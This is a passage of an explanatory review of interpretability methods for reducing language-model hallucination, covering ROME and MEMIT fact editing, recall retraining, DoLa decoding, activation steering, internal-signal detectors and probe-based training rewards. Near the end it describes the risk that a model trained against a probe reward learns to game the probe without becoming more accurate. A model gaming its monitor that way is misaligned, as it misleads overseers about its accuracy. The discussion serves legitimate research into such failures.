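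A probe that only detects errors may not need to read any particular one of several interchangeable neurons, as long as it works on the questions users actually ask. Showing where hallucination arises requires a stricter comparison. Cavus and colleagues propose suppressing neurons that are highly correlated with the selected ones, instead of neurons chosen at random, but leave this test for future work. If suppressing the correlated neurons had the same effect, there would be no reason to single out the selected neurons as the place where hallucination arises.

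## Whether acting on the inside of the model reduces hallucination

Cavus's team could detect false answers from a handful of neurons, but suppressing those neurons barely changed what the model wrote. Other researchers have intervened more forcefully by rewriting stored facts, retraining the steps of recall, altering activations while the model runs, or using internal signals to flag errors and reward corrections. Any of these methods can also make correct answers wrong, so judging them requires counting the new errors as well as the corrected ones.

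### Writing a new fact into the weights

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model states a different fact. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues published together with their causal tracing results. ROME edits the second weight matrix, W, in one feed-forward layer. On their account, this matrix turns a pattern of activations (the key) into a vector of properties (the value). For a subject with key k, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix:

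W_new = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, so the layer now produces the new value for that subject. For another subject with key k′, the layer's output shifts by v − Wk multiplied by uᵀk′/(uᵀk), a fraction that measures how much the edit affects the other subject.

The simplest choice for u is k itself. Suppose the Space Needle activates two neurons at 1 each, and another landmark activates only the first, also at 1. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris then changes the output for the other landmark half as much as the output for the Space Needle. ROME reduces this spillover by using u = C⁻¹k, where C records how active the neurons are, individually and in pairs, over a large sample of text. If the first neuron has an average squared activation of 9, the second has 1, and their activations are unrelated, u becomes (1/9, 1) and the spillover falls from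 a half to a tenth, because the edit now relies mostly on the neuron that few other subjects activate.

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can edit many facts at once. It spreads each change over several layers.

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the probability that a model places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score is the same calculation for other wordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score falls if the edit changes answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris.

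ROME had an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J. But none of the three scores measures whether the model's other statements fit the new fact, and the edit that Niu's team made to Canada's capital failed in this respect. The standard test set, CounterFact, also consists of edits that insert false facts, so a high score shows that a method can control the model's answers, not that it reduces the model's errors.

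Yu and colleagues measured the side effects of editing models to correct real errors. They used MEND, a method that trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the edited Llama 2 kept 86.9% of the answers it had previously got right. On TruthfulQA it kept only 40.5%, and it answered 33.7% of the reworded problem questions correctly. GPT-J kept 83.7% on TruthfulQA. The researchers used MEND's default settings, so better tuning might have limited the damage.

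### Does it help to know where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit partly from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also identifies the right layer to edit for an individual fact. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, each at nine of the model's 28 layers. They also traced each fact at those layers, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward outputs at a time.

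If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the rewrite score from the tracing effect, the choice of layer, or both:

| Information used | Share of the variation in rewrite scores explained |
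|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing therefore added a tenth of a percentage point. This is probably partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain.

The researchers also tried tasks and methods that leave more room for differences. They erased facts, strengthened facts the model already had, and used MEMIT and fine-tuning as well as ROME. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in these tests, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that copies the tracing set-up, in which the edited model must give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts.

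Changing a model's answer by editing a component doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there. Researchers commonly take such a change as support, as Dai's team did with knowledge neurons, but ROME can change an answer by editing a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues partly defend tracing. They think it shows where information about a fact appears during a run, whereas an editor needs to know where a change will alter the output. Tracing helped reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others.

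They also suggest that editing elsewhere can work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large addition from one layer can override the rest. If five layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that makes a sixth layer add 10 to the score for "Paris" will outweigh them, even though the sixth layer held none of the original fact. Hase and colleagues find this explanation puzzling, because later layers normally depend on particular information from earlier ones.

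The study also covers only short English prompts, two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and edits to whole layers, so a finer method might identify better targets in a newer model. Hase and colleagues consider it unlikely that interpretability will never improve editing. But a developer using ROME today can choose a layer by trying several, without tracing the fact first.

### Errors that nobody has found

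Even with a perfect editing method, someone has to notice that an answer is wrong and find the right one. Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions in AA-Omniscience. A developer with the answer key could edit all of those facts and greatly improve the score, but the model would still make errors on obscure questions outside the test.

The same limit applies to facts the model never learned. Writing one stranger's birthday into the weights doesn't teach the model to abstain when asked about another's. Once someone has checked a fact, a developer can avoid spillover by putting it in a document for the model to retrieve instead of editing the weights.

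Editing makes more sense for a short list of known errors that many users encounter, such as a popular misconception or the name of a former office-holder. In those cases the model gives the same wrong answer each time, and people already know the correction.

### Training the steps of recall

Yu's team tried to repair recall more generally. They had traced some errors to feed-forward layers that retrieve too little about the subject, and others to attention that fails to select the answer. Their training method acts on both. For a question with right answer y, to which the model gave the wrong answer y′, it minimises:

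loss = L − λ × [Σ log p_m(y) + Σ log (p_a(y) / p_a(y′))]

L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ sets the weight of the extra terms. The method applies the logit lens to the outputs of feed-forward layers to get p_m and to attention outputs to get p_a, then sums the terms over chosen ranges of layers.

A model might place the composer Conti in Rome instead of Florence. If a feed-forward output gives "Florence" a probability of 0.01, its term adds 4.6 to the loss before weighting; at 0.1, it adds 2.3. If an attention output gives "Florence" 0.02 and "Rome" 0.08, its term adds log 4, or about 1.4, and falls to zero once the two probabilities are equal. Training therefore raises the probability of "Florence" in both outputs and lowers that of "Rome" in the attention output.

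The researchers trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly. They then tested it on GPT-4's rewordings of those questions and on the questions it had originally answered correctly. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2:

| Method | Reworded errors now right: Natural Questions | Reworded errors now right: TruthfulQA | Right answers kept: Natural Questions | Right answers kept: TruthfulQA |
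|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu's method | 47.6% | 48.2% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 44.1% | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| MEND | 39.8% | 33.7% | 86.9% | 40.5% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 27.5% | 36.8% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| DoLa | 27.0% | 43.4% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

On Natural Questions, the new method corrected more errors than ordinary fine-tuning and kept 13 points more of the correct answers. It also corrected the most errors of any method on that benchmark, both in Pythia (46.9%) and in GPT-J (43.8%). On TruthfulQA, DoLa corrected slightly more of Pythia's errors than the new method did (46.6% against 45.9%).

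These figures don't show that the models hallucinate less on new questions. The reworded questions have the same answers as the training questions, so the test measures how well each model learned answers it had just been given. New questions would be a stricter test, particularly because Gekhman's team found that fine-tuning on unknown facts can damage other answers. Yu's results on previously correct answers suggest that this damage was small, but they don't cover questions that the model had never answered correctly and wasn't trained on.

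The comparison also lacks a score for the unmodified model on the reworded questions. That model might have answered some of them correctly, since rewording a question can be enough to make recall succeed. On Natural Questions, an answer counts as correct only if it contains the exact correct text, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a made-up name.

It is also unclear whether the improvement came from acting on the right components. The main comparison tests the method against other techniques, but not against the same extra terms applied to different layers. That comparison would be worth making because of Hase's findings. If the gain were just as large with other layers, it would come from the additional training signal and have little to do with the account of where recall fails.

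### Changing how the model runs

Developers can also leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is writing. DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how the model picks each token. It uses the logit lens to compare a late layer with an earlier one and favours tokens that have become more likely:

score = log p_late(token) − log p_early(token)

Suppose an early layer gives "Rome" a probability of 0.30 and "Florence" 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.40 and 0.30. The model would normally choose "Rome". But DoLa would choose "Florence", because its probability rose by a factor of 6, while that of "Rome" rose by a factor of only 1.3. Jiang's team found that wrong outputs often appear in much earlier layers than right ones, which partly justifies this comparison. The comparison can fail when the right answer also appears early.

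In Yu's tests, Llama 2 lost about 30% of its correct answers on Natural Questions when decoding with DoLa. Fine-tuning and Yu's method corrected more errors than DoLa, but the comparison is unfair because they trained on the answers to the test questions and DoLa did not. Losing that many correct answers is still a serious drawback.

*Inference-Time Intervention*, which Li, Patel and colleagues also published in 2023, helped popularise steering for truthfulness. The method uses probes to find directions in the activations that distinguish true from false statements, then pushes the model along them as it writes. Steering can change whether a model answers, though in Ferrando's experiments it could also stop the model from answering about a well-known player.

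Cherukuri and Varshney propose varying the push according to the model's state. They average the model's activations over 1,000 prompts with little content, such as "Hello", and measure how close its current activations are to that average. They theorize that activations too close to this average lose the details of the prompt, so later layers produce much the same output whatever the user asked.

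They report that moving the activations of factual answers towards such a state made hallucination more likely, and that steering by distance made it less likely without retraining the model. Distance is of little use for common misconceptions, where the activations for true and false answers often overlap.

### Errors fixed and errors caused

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent account of the trade-off. In the study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acted as a software agent on live websites, with tasks such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax. At each step, the prompt listed the actions the page allowed. The model sometimes chose an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated in this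 sense.

These errors contradict the prompt, so they don't depend on a stored fact. But they resemble factual hallucinations in that the model produces something typical of the situation. For example, many websites have a search box, and the invented elements often had names such as "Search" or "Find".

Aghzal and colleagues first tried to locate the components responsible for hallucination. They then tripled the output of selected attention heads and halved the output of selected feed-forward layers. They also steered the model along the direction a probe had learned for telling hallucinated actions from valid ones. The last column of the table applies their results to 1,000 actions, 326 of which would be hallucinated without intervention.

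| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Hallucinated actions per 1,000 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 326 |
| Ten selected heads, feed-forward layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 335 |
| All heads in layer 22, feed-forward layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27, feed-forward layers 22–24 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% | 96 |

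In the second row, the intervention fixes a larger percentage of hallucinated actions than it breaks of valid ones, but the agent still ends up hallucinating slightly more because it started with twice as many valid actions as hallucinated ones. The best combination of heads and layers removes only about 13 hallucinations per 1,000 actions, while steering removes about 230. But an action counts as fixed if it is possible on the page, so it may still be the wrong step for the task.

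The steering result depends on the format of the prompt. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list with the same content, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction evidently mixed information about hallucination with information about the list's layout, so a developer would have to repeat the test whenever the prompt changed.

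Aghzal and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, and it predicted hallucinated actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. But boosting single feed-forward layers tended to produce garbled text instead of the agent's usual plausible inventions. Prediction and steering both worked reasonably well without showing which components cause the error.

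### Using internal signals to catch errors

A system can also read the model's activations, without changing them, to decide which answers to withhold or check. HalluSAE, the detector from Chen and colleagues, does this for Gemma 2 9B. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find layers where the activations for true and false answers diverge, then trains a probe on 100 of the autoencoder's directions.

The researchers trained it on 1,440 examples from HaluEval, a collection of true and hallucinated answers. They tested it on 360 other HaluEval examples and on 4,000 TriviaQA answers, half of them false. The table compares its AUC with that of four other methods.

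| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope (trained on activations) | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA (trained on activations) | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy (compares several answers) | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares several answers) | 0.638 | 0.635 |

The TriviaQA column is the better guide to ordinary use because HalluSAE wasn't trained on that material. On TriviaQA, HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope shrinks from 0.085 to 0.015. It still beats semantic entropy by 0.085, and it doesn't need to generate several answers to the same question. But the results cover only one model from 2024.

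Choosing the right layers made little difference on new material. The detector's AUC on TriviaQA was 0.80 with directions from layers 23 to 35, 0.79 with all 42 layers, and 0.76 with 13 random ones. Choosing the right directions mattered more, since random directions from layers 23 to 35 gave 0.64. The activations for true and false answers separate in these layers, but Chen and colleagues didn't try to find where the model stores the facts.

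Some of the directions correspond to narrow errors. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993, and another when it confused pairs such as Tesla and Edison. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could suppress such directions to prevent the errors, but they tested only detection.

### Using probes as a training reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used probes both to find false claims and to train the model to deal with them. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and they used Google's Gemma 3 12B assistant. Their system works as follows:

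1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question about a subject such as biology, law or history.
2. One probe marks the stretches of text that make factual claims, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If that probability is above 0.7, the system asks Gemma in a separate prompt whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and Gemma writes a response.
4. During training, further probes score the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses with high scores, provided they are also readable and on topic.

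To train the probes, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro find the claims in Gemma's answers and check them with web search. Gemini also judged which retractions and corrections were good. The trained probes could then score new responses without web searches. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check every response would have cost an estimated $344,000.

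Prasad and colleagues report that the full system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original Gemma. This figure requires the probes to run alongside the trained model and Gemma to write 32 candidate responses for each flagged claim, from which the system picks one using the probes. The researchers divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
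| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| After a correction appears in the answer, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

Training alone therefore accounts for 10 points. With the same monitor and its own corrections added to the answer, the original Gemma reduced hallucination by about 31%, more than half of the headline figure, without reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit depends on monitoring the model while it writes and putting corrections where they can influence the next sentences.

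The monitor misses many errors. With corrections added to the answer, it caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The trained model corrected 22% of the errors the monitor caught, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

A developer could move the threshold to change the balance between catching errors and interrupting true statements. If the probe's estimates are accurate, flagging claims above 0.7 leaves unflagged any claim with at least a 30% chance of being right. A medical system might instead flag everything above 0.25, which corresponds to the 75% confidence target that Kalai and colleagues use as an example. It would then catch more errors but also interrupt more true statements. The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged claim, because an unnecessary search does less harm than withdrawing a correct answer.

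The closest this system comes to abstaining is retracting a claim after the model has made it. Gemma also writes its corrections from memory. A developer could instead have the monitor trigger a web search, which would help when the model doesn't have the right fact. Prasad and colleagues used search to create labels but didn't test it as a response to a flagged claim. They suggest sending a claim to a more expensive checker when the probe's output is uncertain.

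When the system chose among 256 responses, selecting with the probes on Gemma's activations did nearly 15 points better than selecting by the marks out of ten that Gemma gave its own responses. The activations held information about response quality that this grading prompt didn't bring out.

Training showed little sign of damaging the model in other ways. The model made about as many claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it didn't improve by saying less. With corrections added during writing, the number of claims fell to 59.1. Scores on most standard tests changed by one point or less, but MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of an answer break down.

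A model trained with a probe as its reward may also learn to produce activations that score well without making its answers more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could raise its score only by changing its text. They warn that with longer training, the model might still learn to get around the probes.

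The evaluation also calls for some caution because Gemini graded the final answers with largely the same prompts and tools that the researchers used to create the training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation wouldn't reveal it. The researchers checked samples by hand, but an independent grader would give stronger evidence.

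### The routes compared

| Route | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Did it need to know where facts are stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing facts | A known error or outdated fact | ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J (Hase and colleagues) | It needs a layer that edits well, which tracing doesn't identify |
| Retraining recall | Failure to retrieve or select an answer | Llama 2 got 47.6% of reworded training questions right and kept 95.5% of its correct answers (Yu and colleagues) | It uses the general roles of layers, not the location of each fact |
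| Contrasting layers | A misleading answer that appears early | DoLa corrected 46.6% of Pythia's reworded TruthfulQA errors and kept 88.4% of its correct answers (Yu and colleagues) | No |
| Scaling selected components | Actions a web page doesn't allow | 8.9% fixed and 2.4% broken (Aghzal and colleagues) | No stored facts involved, but it did require choosing components |
| Steering | Actions a web page doesn't allow | 85% fixed and 7% broken, with a much weaker effect in another format (Aghzal and colleagues) | No |
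| Detecting errors | False answers with a recognisable internal signal | AUC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy (Chen and colleagues) | No |
| Monitoring and rewarding with probes | False claims in long answers | 58% reduction for the full system, 10 points of it from the trained model alone (Prasad and colleagues) | No |
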